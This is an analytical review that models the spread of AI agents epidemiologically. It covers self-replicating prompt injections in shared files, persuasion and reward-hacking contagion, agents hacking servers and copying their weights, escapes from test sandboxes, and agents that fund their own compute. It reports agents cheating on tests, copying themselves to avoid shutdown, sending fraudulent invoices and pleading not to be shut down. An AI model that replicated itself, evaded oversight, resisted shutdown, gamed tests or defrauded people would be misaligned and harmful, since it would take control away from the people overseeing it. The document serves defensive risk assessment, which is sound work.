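Some diseases survive outside their hosts, as cholera does in water, and these instructions survive in shared files. In one DeepSeek run, an assistant wrote an infected file at step 5 that directly infected 14 others over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants infected through them made up 22 of the 30 cases. In another run, a line of infections produced no new cases for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. Infected files also remained when an assistant resisted them. One assistant read its infected file and ignored the instructions, but three others later read the same file, and they and the assistants they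 infected made up 25 of that run's 28 cases.

A model of this needs two rates of removal. Suppose an infected assistant writes w infected files per step, and someone cleans infected assistants at rate γ. Each infected file infects ρ clean assistants per step and goes out of use at rate δ. Then early in the outbreak

R = (w/γ) × (ρ/δ)

Cleaning assistants' memories faster raises γ and lowers R. But cleaning every memory at once would leave the infected files in place, and each would go on to infect about ρ/δ assistants. For example, if 20 files each infected another 0.5 assistants on average, they would cause ten new cases, possibly including assistants that had just been cleaned. *Share-Borne AI Virus* concludes that resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak. This is an inference from how long files stayed infectious, as the experiments did not measure what happens after a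 reset.

The researchers suggest screening the most widely read files first. Among assistants infected by step 30, the top 20% of spreaders caused 62% of transmissions. Preventing all of those transmissions would cut the early R from 1.66 to about 0.6. That estimate is optimistic, because defenders would have to pick out the right files in advance, and an assistant that missed one infected file might encounter another. Still, a company can count a file's readers, and that count identified the biggest spreader in each of those three runs.

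Assistants' saved memories can also be screened. The researchers ran an existing classifier on them, and it flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones. It also flagged all 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions, such as a reminder to confirm a total before ordering. Screening instead for instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user reduced these false alarms to 4. The attack text was finalized before this test, and an attacker who knew about the classifier would presumably tune the text to get past it.

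### Ideas that persuade

The instructions in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are disguised as routine rules for handling documents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion. They set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a cause to promote by private message, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the cause.

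Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted the cause of AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models did not. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune, and it requires the fewest resources of any vaccine in this literature.

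In most of these tests, the first agent could message all five others. High adoption in this arrangement shows that one agent can persuade five, which is source-driven spread and provides little evidence about R. Another version tested contagion better because the first agent could reach only one other, which had to pass the idea on. Adoption was low, although the idea sometimes spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues had developed these messages for the easier arrangement, so messages developed for the harder one might do better. The researchers also got ideas to spread along chains of agents that met briefly and then lost their conversation history. They judge the risk to be "real but currently limited".

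### Cheating by example

Bad behavior can spread between agents without an attacker writing anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

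Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The share reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings.

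The planted cheater cannot have directly caused all the cheating, because its six neighbours were only 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, and 11% cheated in the first round after its cheat. If 2% of agents cheat without any example, about four of the 191 will start cheating on their own in a typical round. Each network therefore probably had several introductions, and attributing them all to the planted agent would overstate its R.

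Vaid does not calculate R, but we can make a crude guess from the numbers. About four or five of a cheater's six neighbours were free to copy it, and if 44% of them did, one cheater would lead to about two more. This estimate is probably too high, because many agents had more than one cheating neighbour.

Agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record copied it. The rejected code was still there to read, much like an infected file that one assistant has ignored. An honest warning worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat with no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after a second.

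The cheating did not last long unless the conversation continued. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The 70% fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Removal was therefore almost automatic in these experiments, whereas the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept their instructions in memory from one task to the next.

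Susceptibility also varied widely between models. Most of the network and warning results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in nearly every case after seeing accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

### One model per population

That variation makes these values of R hard to apply to real offices. Every assistant in a *Share-Borne AI Virus* run used the same model, and the attack text was tuned to that model. In a mixed population, assistants on other models might ignore the text, which would have the same effect as vaccinating them. At an R of 1.66, the outbreak could not grow if slightly more than 40% of assistants were immune.

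Tuning is cheap, however, so an attacker could prepare several texts. Finding one that worked cost the researchers $1.71 in calls to GPT-OSS-120B and $198.58 in calls to Luna, which took 4,002 trial runs. They stopped searching for one that worked on the stronger Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, as it did for Luna, but they did not test any of the strongest models.

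### Evidence from outside the experiments

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had found self-replicating prompt injections that worked on its own GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 models through email, files and Slack messages. They came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses when it trains its production models. OpenAI was looking for such attacks, although *Share-Borne AI Virus* says that they "emerged" during training. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had made self-repetition one of the attacker's goals when it trained GPT-5.6 in June.

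*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls. According to IT之家's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026), OpenAI published the finding because this type of attack was new, not because of a real incident. The examples show that an agent can be made to copy an injection into its output, but they don't give a value for R, which would require a population of agents and a count of who infected whom. OpenAI now trains new models against these attacks and expects those models to resist them better.

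There is little evidence of sustained spread in real use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with prompt injections on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, within 72 hours. These posts are introductions, and the count does not show whether any agent that read one then wrote another. Agents have certainly influenced each other on a large scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had shared an unauthorised message board and 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. However, a board that everyone reads is more like a common source of infection than a chain of infections.

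## Models that copy themselves onto other machines

An agent that installs a copy of itself on a new machine can spread to machines where nobody has set up an agent, which instructions passed between agents cannot do. It has to get into the machine, transfer its weights and scaffold, and start them so that the new copy works without the original. Researchers have demonstrated all these steps in laboratories, sometimes in a single run. How far such copies would spread outside a laboratory depends on how many suitable machines they could find and break into before somebody removed them.

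### Setting up a copy

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could copy themselves onto another machine without having to break into it. They gave the agents access to the target machine and told them to make a separate, running copy of themselves, without explaining how. They built the agents on 32 models and ran ten trials with each. A trial succeeded if both the copied model and its scaffold were running and answered requests.

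Agents built on 11 of the 32 models succeeded. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Both rates are rough because each comes from only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the group's earlier paper on two models, found statistical gaps there too.

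At about the same time, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they passed many of the component tests and were improving rapidly. This result is compatible with the Fudan finding because RepliBench also tests whether models can obtain resources, steal the weights and stay on a machine for a long time, and the main Fudan task required much less of this.

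Setting up the copy was also the hard part in an experiment by Palisade Research. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents had to break into a server before copying anything onto it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only 2. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 29 of 36. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called this trajectory "genuinely new". The servers were so weak that the older model broke into them every time, so nearly all the improvement was in installing the copy. The trend is therefore poor evidence about attacks on well-defended machines.

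In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied how well small models handle unfamiliar hardware. They report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

Copies could also learn from earlier copies. When small models left notes for the next generation, success at the setup task rose from 45% to as high as 84%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The SIR model leaves this out because it keeps the transmission rate β constant. If R rises in proportion to the setup success rate, a worm with an R of 0.6 at 45% success reaches 1.1 at 84%. Similarly, some animal viruses spread poorly between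 people at first, but a chain of infections may last long enough for the virus to adapt and its R to rise above 1. The notes would presumably help less when the next machine is of a type that no earlier copy has seen.

### From success rates to a reproduction number

The best-known figure from the Palisade study is a success rate of 81%. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task, and it applies to only one of the models:

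| Model that did the work | Model it copied | Working copies, without refusals | Working copies, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights stayed on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. Any second generation would therefore consist of Qwen agents with Qwen's success rate, and the 81% rate applies only to the first step.

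Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. They started the copied Qwen3.5-122B on its new machine and gave it another server to target, with a different security flaw. It succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. Because the servers differed, the lower rate at the third step doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation.

These percentages are chances of success per attempt. To get R, multiply by the number of attempts a copy makes before somebody removes it:

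R = attempts per copy × chance of success

If each copy makes one attempt, R at the third step is 0.06, and the chance of a chain of three successes is about 1 in 1,000. But a copy that fails can try again. Air and colleagues found that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days. With a 6% success rate, that gives an R of about 15 if the copy never runs out of equally weak servers.

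So the same measurements are consistent with an R of 0.06 or 15, depending on how long copies last and how many targets they can find. The experiment tested neither factor, and its prompt named the server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in practice is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right hardware.

In one demonstration, a person gave the first agent a single prompt, and the agents carried out the rest of the chain without help. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Each machine had exactly one next target, so R could not have exceeded 1. The demonstration shows that a copy can do everything its parent did, which is the minimum requirement for an epidemic.

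### A week on 33 machines

An experiment led from the University of Toronto comes closest to an outbreak, because the agents chose their own targets. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent from an attacking machine, told it nothing about the network's layout, and let it spread for seven days. The agents used an open-weight model from 2025 small enough to run on a single GPU.

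Across the 15 runs, the agents made 954 attempts on machines. They identified the flaw in 785, took full control in 346 and started a working copy in 306, an average of 20.4 copies per run. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations.

Suppose there were exactly five generations and every copy produced R more. Counting the attacking machine as 1, the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵ = 21.4

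which gives an R of about 1.5. In the run that Guan and colleagues chose to illustrate, the worm reached 27 machines in five generations, and the same calculation gives 1.6.

The number of infected machines rose in a straight line at first and then more slowly, whereas this equation predicts that each generation will be 1.5 times as large as the one before. The worm infected roughly three machines a day until it reached half the network, after about five days, and then about two a day. A network this small leaves little room for exponential growth, as in the experiments with 30 assistants. The computing supply may also have limited growth, because all the agents sent their requests to a shared pool of GPUs. If that pool was fully busy, twenty agents would have got no more answers per hour than ten.

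The machines had no antivirus software and nobody removed the copies, so the removal rate γ was zero and R0 has no finite value. The figure of 1.5 comes from a seven-day run, and a longer run would probably have given a different one.

The rate of copying is more useful. If growth was steady up to the halfway point, the copies in each run were active for roughly 85 machine-days in total and produced 20.4 new copies, or about one for every four days a copy was active. Defenders who cleaned each infected machine within four days would on average have kept R below 1. They would have had less time at the start, perhaps only a day, because nearly every machine was still available to infect.

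Even this rate does not apply to the internet, because Guan and colleagues planted at least one exploitable flaw in every machine, and every machine could reach every other. If only one machine in 50 has a flaw the agents can use, and a hopeless target takes them as long as a promising one, a copy needs about 200 days to produce another. The real figure could be better or worse for the defenders. Agents might learn to abandon hardened machines quickly, and on the internet they would not run out of targets after 33, but the average of 1.5 does not measure either effect.

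The reproduction number also mostly describes the spread of the scaffold. Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. On the other 28, the worm installed its software and sent requests to a model running elsewhere. In the main runs even the five used the shared pool, so the weights did not spread. Guan and colleagues tested copying the weights separately on machines with real GPUs, and the agents set up both the model and a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts.

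A worm with this design needs new GPUs as it grows. If one in 6.6 infected machines has a GPU, as in this network, each GPU machine must be able to serve six or seven agents. Otherwise the number of agents grows faster than the computing supply, and each agent slows down. The main runs could not reveal this limit, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the measured speed may be too high for an attacker who starts with a single GPU machine.

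### The time it takes to send a model

The Slammer worm's code fitted into one packet of 404 bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes 72 minutes. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size cuts this to 18 minutes.

If each machine gets the weights from the one that infected it, the generation interval can't be shorter than the transfer time. A machine with that connection could send at most 20 full copies a day, or 80 compressed ones. The Toronto agents produced one copy every four days, so the transfer would be a minor delay for a worm like theirs. Most of the time goes on working out how to break in, which took hundreds of requests to the model for each target, so faster GPUs would speed up such a worm far more than faster networks would.

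A model can also copy itself without sending its weights to the new machine. In a few of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it. Agents that did this would spread from machine to machine, while the weights came from a central source. Hugging Face could try to block those downloads, but other sites also host popular models.

A transfer of this size is much easier to notice than a worm that fits in one packet. Air and colleagues list other signs, such as unusual GPU activity and network scanning, but warn that these are routine at companies that work with AI, which own many of the machines that could run a copy. A large transfer would stand out more in people's homes. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from Anthropic's research that internet providers could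 look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate.

### Spreading over cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman asked whether a worm needs powerful machines. They bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across them. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

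Kimwolf, the botnet of TV boxes, infected more than two million devices. According to Stanciuc, a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or one H100 for every 50,000 boxes. In groups of 15, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model. At the measured speed, those copies would produce a total of 52,000 tokens a second, not the 80,000 that 华尔街见闻 reports.

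For the copying experiment, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices, infected one and told the agent to spread to the others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models completed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices, not a copy of itself. That model was among those that could not complete the task, so the installed models would very probably have stopped spreading if somebody had switched off GLM-5.2. The spread was source-driven, and the installed weights had an R of about zero even though nearly every device ended up infected.

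Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that self-copying small models may be possible soon afterwards. But the devices in this simplified test required no login, and a worm would also have to get into devices that do.

They expect such a worm to be slow, with each copy taking a day or more and the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, growing from one device to two million would take 21 doublings, or about nine weeks. Defenders would have far more time than they had against Slammer, which infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. But they would have no central server to seize, and the makers of cheap TV boxes have rarely shown much interest in fixing them.

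### How many machines could run a copy

A susceptible host for a self-copying agent needs a flaw the agent can exploit and, unless the agent uses a model elsewhere, enough memory for the weights. The experiments give some idea of the hardware:

| Size of model | Hardware that ran it |
| --- | --- |
| 122 billion parameters | Two H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each |
| 27 billion | One A100 GPU with 80 GB |
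| 26 billion | 15 TV boxes with 4 GB each |
| 8 billion | Eight of nine types of hardware tested |
| 1 billion | One small computer with 4 GB that also controls a home's lights |

The last row comes from a hobby experiment, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than most people read, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. A version with 4 billion parameters did not fit, because it needed 3.6 GB and the computer had 3 GB free. Models that fit on the cheapest devices are probably too weak to carry out an attack, so a model that might manage one would have to be split across many of them.

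No good count of the more powerful machines exists. Guan and colleagues point out that millions of GPUs of the classes they used have shipped. Most are presumably in data centres where outsiders cannot reach them directly, and Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs.

In a hypothetical example, two million GPUs are installed in 250,000 servers, eight to a server. If 5% of the servers are reachable from the internet and 10% of those have a flaw the agent can use, 1,250 hosts are susceptible, compared with about 360,000 for Code Red. A worm that tried random addresses at Code Red's rate of about ten a second would need four days to find one of them. A list of likely servers would shorten the search considerably but would not increase the number of susceptible hosts.

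Servers that already run an open-weight model and accept requests from the internet are the most obvious hosts for a model that copies itself, since they have the memory and the software. An internet scan can count the servers that respond, but as with exposed copies of OpenClaw, it doesn't show how many an agent could take over. A worm may also be able to use some of them without breaking in, if they answer requests from anyone.

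A worm of the Toronto type has two groups of susceptible hosts. Millions of devices are vulnerable, and almost any of them can hold the scaffold. Far fewer have the GPUs to run the model, and the worm cannot grow for long without those machines. Protecting the GPU machines first would be like protecting the hubs in a network.

### Why one patch is no longer enough

A single patch protected a server from the Code Red worm, but an agent that looks for any flaw in a machine can still get in through one that hasn't been patched.

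Suppose a worm has an R0 of 3 and owners fix any given flaw on 80% of machines. If the worm depends on a single flaw, 20% of machines remain open and R falls to 0.6. Now suppose every machine starts with five flaws that the worm can use, and owners fix each with the same 80% probability, independently of the others. Only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of machines have no flaw left, so R is still 2 and the worm keeps spreading, even though the same rate of fixes would have stopped the older, single-flaw worm.

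Patched machines can also become susceptible again when somebody publishes a new flaw. Let P be the share of machines that are fully patched and ξ the rate at which new flaws reopen them. The first SIR equation becomes

dS/dt = −βSI + ξP

The added term makes this a form of the SIRS model. For ordinary worms ξ is close to zero, because a person has to write a new version of the worm to exploit a new flaw. Guan and colleagues tested whether their agents could exploit new flaws without being rewritten. They added three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the AI model's training had ended, and supplied public information about the flaws while the agents were running. The agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

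The agents also collected passwords on infected machines and shared them, and they could break into some targets only with a password from elsewhere in the network. An infection could therefore make more machines susceptible, whereas in the SIR model the number of susceptible hosts only falls as an outbreak grows.

A machine's susceptibility also depended on how long the attacks continued. About a third of all attempts produced a copy, so if every attempt had the same chance of success, a machine would withstand five attempts only 14% of the time. Some machines were much harder to compromise and would last longer, but one failed attack was still little evidence that a machine was safe.

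Patching still helps, because a machine with no usable flaw is safe until somebody finds a new one. But defences that do not depend on the particular flaw become more valuable. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking identity at every request. This reduces the number of machines each infected one can reach, which lowers β whatever method the agent uses.

### Weak targets and outside help

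According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that in Anthropic's experiment the researchers' own software had launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. He argued that the researchers had designed the experiment to succeed and still had not shown what they claimed in their headline.

Similar objections apply to the other experiments, because each group supplied something that a real worm would have to find for itself:

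| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What they did not test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Access to the target machine | Breaking in |
| Air and colleagues | The target's address and one easy flaw | Finding targets, getting past defences |
| Guan and colleagues | A flaw in every machine, a shared pool of GPUs | Sparse targets, active defenders |
| Zhou and Freeman | Devices with no login, a larger model to run the attack | A small model spreading by itself |

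The researchers concede most of this. Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton reports. Air and colleagues reply that their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research already shows AI getting better at breaking in. Guan and colleagues argue that the limitations apply to their prototype, not to this class of threat, and that the weaknesses they planted are common in real company networks.

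Both sides are partly right. Models can carry out the separate steps, and they have improved fast enough that objections based on their current skill may soon be out of date. But success at each step in its own favourable test does not give a value of R. The chances of success at each step have to be multiplied together, and the experiments leave out finding targets and surviving removal, which probably matter most.

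Kurtzer's point about orders to spread is not reassuring about criminals, who would give such orders too, but it is relevant to the fear that an agent might start copying itself unprompted. Pan and colleagues report that in some cases an agent copied itself without explicit instructions after it learned, during another task, that people intended to shut it down. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though success at its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

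The answer to the objection about visible traffic is less certain. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces that defenders could monitor for. They warn that an attacker could use the same model to work out how to avoid detection. None of these experiments tested that, so the removal rate γ for a real worm is unknown. Large transfers and busy GPUs are harder to hide than a few kilobytes of code, which gives defenders at least one advantage they lacked against older worms.

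*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents the threat as "less novel than it seems". That is fair with respect to spreading, since machines infected with Conficker kept infecting others after its operators had lost control of them. But the ability to find a way into an unfamiliar type of machine is new.

### Agents that got out of test environments

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached real systems during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models gained internet access by using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about. Anthropic's models already had access because a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments connected to the internet. Their prompt told them that they were in a simulation without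 internet access, and they attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise.

These cases are good evidence that containment can fail at companies that take it seriously, through a new flaw or a simple mistake in the setup. They also show agents breaking into systems that nobody had weakened for an experiment, which partly addresses the criticism of the laboratory targets. In both cases, the companies were testing the models without some of the safeguards they put on public versions.

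They are much weaker evidence about self-sustaining spread. An agent that breaks into a server while its model keeps running in its developer's data centre has gained access to another machine, but it has not produced another copy of itself. Self-sustaining spread would require the weights or a substitute model to run on a machine outside the developer's control, and the new copy to be able to make more. Air and colleagues note that an earlier escape from a test environment, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, involved no transfer of weights.

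A large number of agents is not evidence of copying either. METR counted 700 OpenAI agents in the attack on Hugging Face, but a developer can start that many for a test. To estimate R, investigators would need to know which of the agents, if any, were started by another agent on a machine that OpenAI did not control.

In an epidemic model, an escape is at most an introduction, meaning the arrival of an infection from outside the population. If R is below 1, halving the number of escapes would halve the expected number of copies. If R is above 1, a single escape could be enough to start an outbreak, and a company's safety record over many earlier tests would be little protection. Researchers cannot tell from the escapes so far whether R is above or below 1. An escaped agent is much easier to stop while its weights remain on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model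 off there.

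## Agents that would earn money to rent computers

Cloud companies rent computers to anyone who pays, so an agent with money could get a new machine without breaking into one. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat model called "rogue replication". In it, an agent obtains a model's weights, earns money, spends it on computing power, runs more copies of itself and avoids shutdown. Qu, Zhao and colleagues describe a similar loop in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). They consider such agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that no fully self-sustaining one exists yet.

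The agent may not need the weights. Qu and colleagues point out that it could pay for access to a model, and that some services selling such access accept cryptocurrency. Only the scaffold then spreads, and the company that runs the model can cut off the agent's access, as with most copies of OpenClaw.

### A reproduction number in dollars

Suppose a copy earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run and lasts L days before somebody shuts it down. Starting a new copy costs s dollars. If copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, then

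R = (e − c)L/s

A copy that earns $40 a day, costs $30 a day to run and lasts 20 days makes a surplus of $200. If each new copy costs $100, that surplus pays for two, so R is 2. If the copy lasts only 8 days, R is 0.8 and the line of copies eventually dies out.

This is the SIR formula R0 = β/γ, with β calculated from prices. Each copy starts β = (e − c)/s new copies a day, here 0.1, and the removal rate γ is 1/L. At R = 2, the number of copies doubles about every two weeks.

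Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding once its expected income covers its operating costs, including failed attempts and transaction fees. The agent in the example breaks even at $30 a day, but the population grows only if copies earn more than $35 a day, because each must also pay for its replacement within 20 days. Qu and colleagues' separate condition for growth is that new copies must start faster than defenders take old ones down, which is equivalent to R > 1.

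The formula somewhat overestimates the number of new copies, because a copy can't buy part of a new one. It has to save for ten days first, and may lose its savings if somebody shuts it down before then. If lifetimes vary as they do in the SIR model and unspent savings are lost, the average number of new copies falls from 2 to about 1.5 in the 20-day case, and from 0.8 to 0.4 in the 8-day case.

Different defences act on different terms. These are the changes that would each bring R down from 2 to 0.8:

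| Defence or obstacle | Term | Change needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks make new accounts harder to open | s | $100 to $250 (up 150%) |
| Fraud detection closes accounts sooner | L | 20 days to 8 (down 60%) |
| Competitors take customers, or banks reverse payments | e | $40 to $34 (down 15%) |
| Computing becomes more expensive | c | $30 to $36 (up 20%) |

Small changes in income matter so much here because the agent keeps only a quarter of what it earns. An agent that earned $400 a day at the same cost would have an R of 74, and losing 15% of its income would only lower that to 62. Defenders would do better against such an agent by shortening its life or making new accounts much more expensive.

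### Running out of customers

A worm of the kind that Zhou and Freeman warn about would run on other people's devices for free, so the number of vulnerable devices would limit its spread. An agent that rents computers can use any suitable machine on the market, so it is more likely to run out of profitable work than machines.

Suppose all the work open to these agents is worth $1 million a day, and one copy can earn at most $40 a day. The population grows until competition pushes average income down to $35, which happens at about 28,600 copies. Reducing each copy's life from 20 days to 15 would shrink the population by only about 5%. Reducing it to less than 10 days would bring R below 1 even without competition, and the population would die out. So takedowns could seem to have almost no effect even when they are close to eliminating the population.

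In practice, growth would probably slow earlier, because the first copies would take the best-paid work and leave lower-paid work for later ones. A large population might also drive up the price of the computers it rents, which would raise c.

The owner of an infected machine wants the malware gone, but a cloud company earns money from every copy that pays its rent. The company may therefore have little reason to investigate a customer until somebody complains or a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

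On the other hand, a copy that rents its server loses it if it stops earning and its money runs out, even if nobody has noticed what it is. A worm doesn't face this form of removal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that shutting down servers would become ineffective once an AI system could replicate reliably. That may be true of shutting them down one by one, but copies that couldn't pay would still lose their servers.

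### A simulated fleet that rents its own servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a program that rents servers and copies itself onto them by fixed rules, without a language model. Each copy shares videos over BitTorrent and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its balance and may extend its lease or start a copy on a new server. It starts a copy only if it would still have about 90 days of rent left afterward. A server costs €98 for 30 days.

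The researchers tested the program in a simulated server market with a private Bitcoin network. In one run, they gave the first copy €10,000 and no income. The fleet reached 33 servers within 25 days, then added no more, and the last server expired on day 153. The €10,000 could pay for about 3,060 server-days, however the copies divided it.

The number of servers doubled about every five days during those 25 days, so anyone counting them might have estimated an R well above 1. But the copies were spending savings, and R could not stay above 1 without income. Early growth in a population of agents is therefore weak evidence that they can support themselves, particularly if somebody gave the first one a lot of money.

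In a second run the copies received income, and the fleet lasted for all 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Dogariu and Pouwelse say this run tests the copying mechanism, not whether such a fleet would be profitable. They set the income at ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half of all payments, and they stopped paying whenever the fleet reached 60 servers because their computer could not handle many more.

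The business looks difficult. Each copy rents a single server at retail prices, so the fleet's storage cost about €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the commercial rate. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that the customers would be people whose content other services refuse to host. Other self-funding agents could also have higher costs than their competitors, which would often be companies that buy computing in bulk.

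Each copy also inherited, with small random changes, a "caution" setting that determined how much money it kept in reserve. The less cautious copies reproduced about 50% faster while there was income, and they did not die faster when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured the less cautious copies. Yet at day 450 the most cautious group made up 43% of the fleet and the least cautious 40%, so faster reproduction had not clearly shifted the fleet towards less caution. Pauses in income were short, and a longer one might have killed more of the copies with small reserves.

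The fleet had no central operator, but it was easy to stop. All the copies rented computers from one company, and each copy checked the same code repository every minute and installed whatever it found there. Whoever controlled that repository could have shut down every copy at once.

### Can agents earn more than they cost?

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything except $5 that one agent paid itself. Together they spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on other purchases.

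That comes to about $133 a day per agent for the models alone, about 40 times the rent of one of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers. For agents like these, c is mostly the cost of using the models. Nearly all of them were inactive for most of the 72 hours, which reduced their spending but brought in no income.

The agents' zero earnings need some qualification, because plenty of honest businesses earn nothing in their first three days. Bottleneck Labs also stopped the two agents that had turned to something like fraud. One, running Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The researchers voided the invoices, so nobody knows whether anyone would have paid. If one person had paid a typical invoice of a few hundred dollars, that agent might have come close to covering its costs.

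Email providers had already blocked or limited these agents for sending too many messages. These restrictions lower e as well as L, because an agent that can't contact anyone can't earn money, even if its server is still running.

Other agents beg for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a newsroom was receiving emails from AI agents that asked for $20 and claimed they would otherwise be shut down. Some pretended to be children. The emails are not evidence that anybody paid. In the worked example, a copy would need nearly two $20 gifts a day for the population to grow, and people would presumably give less as more agents wrote to them.

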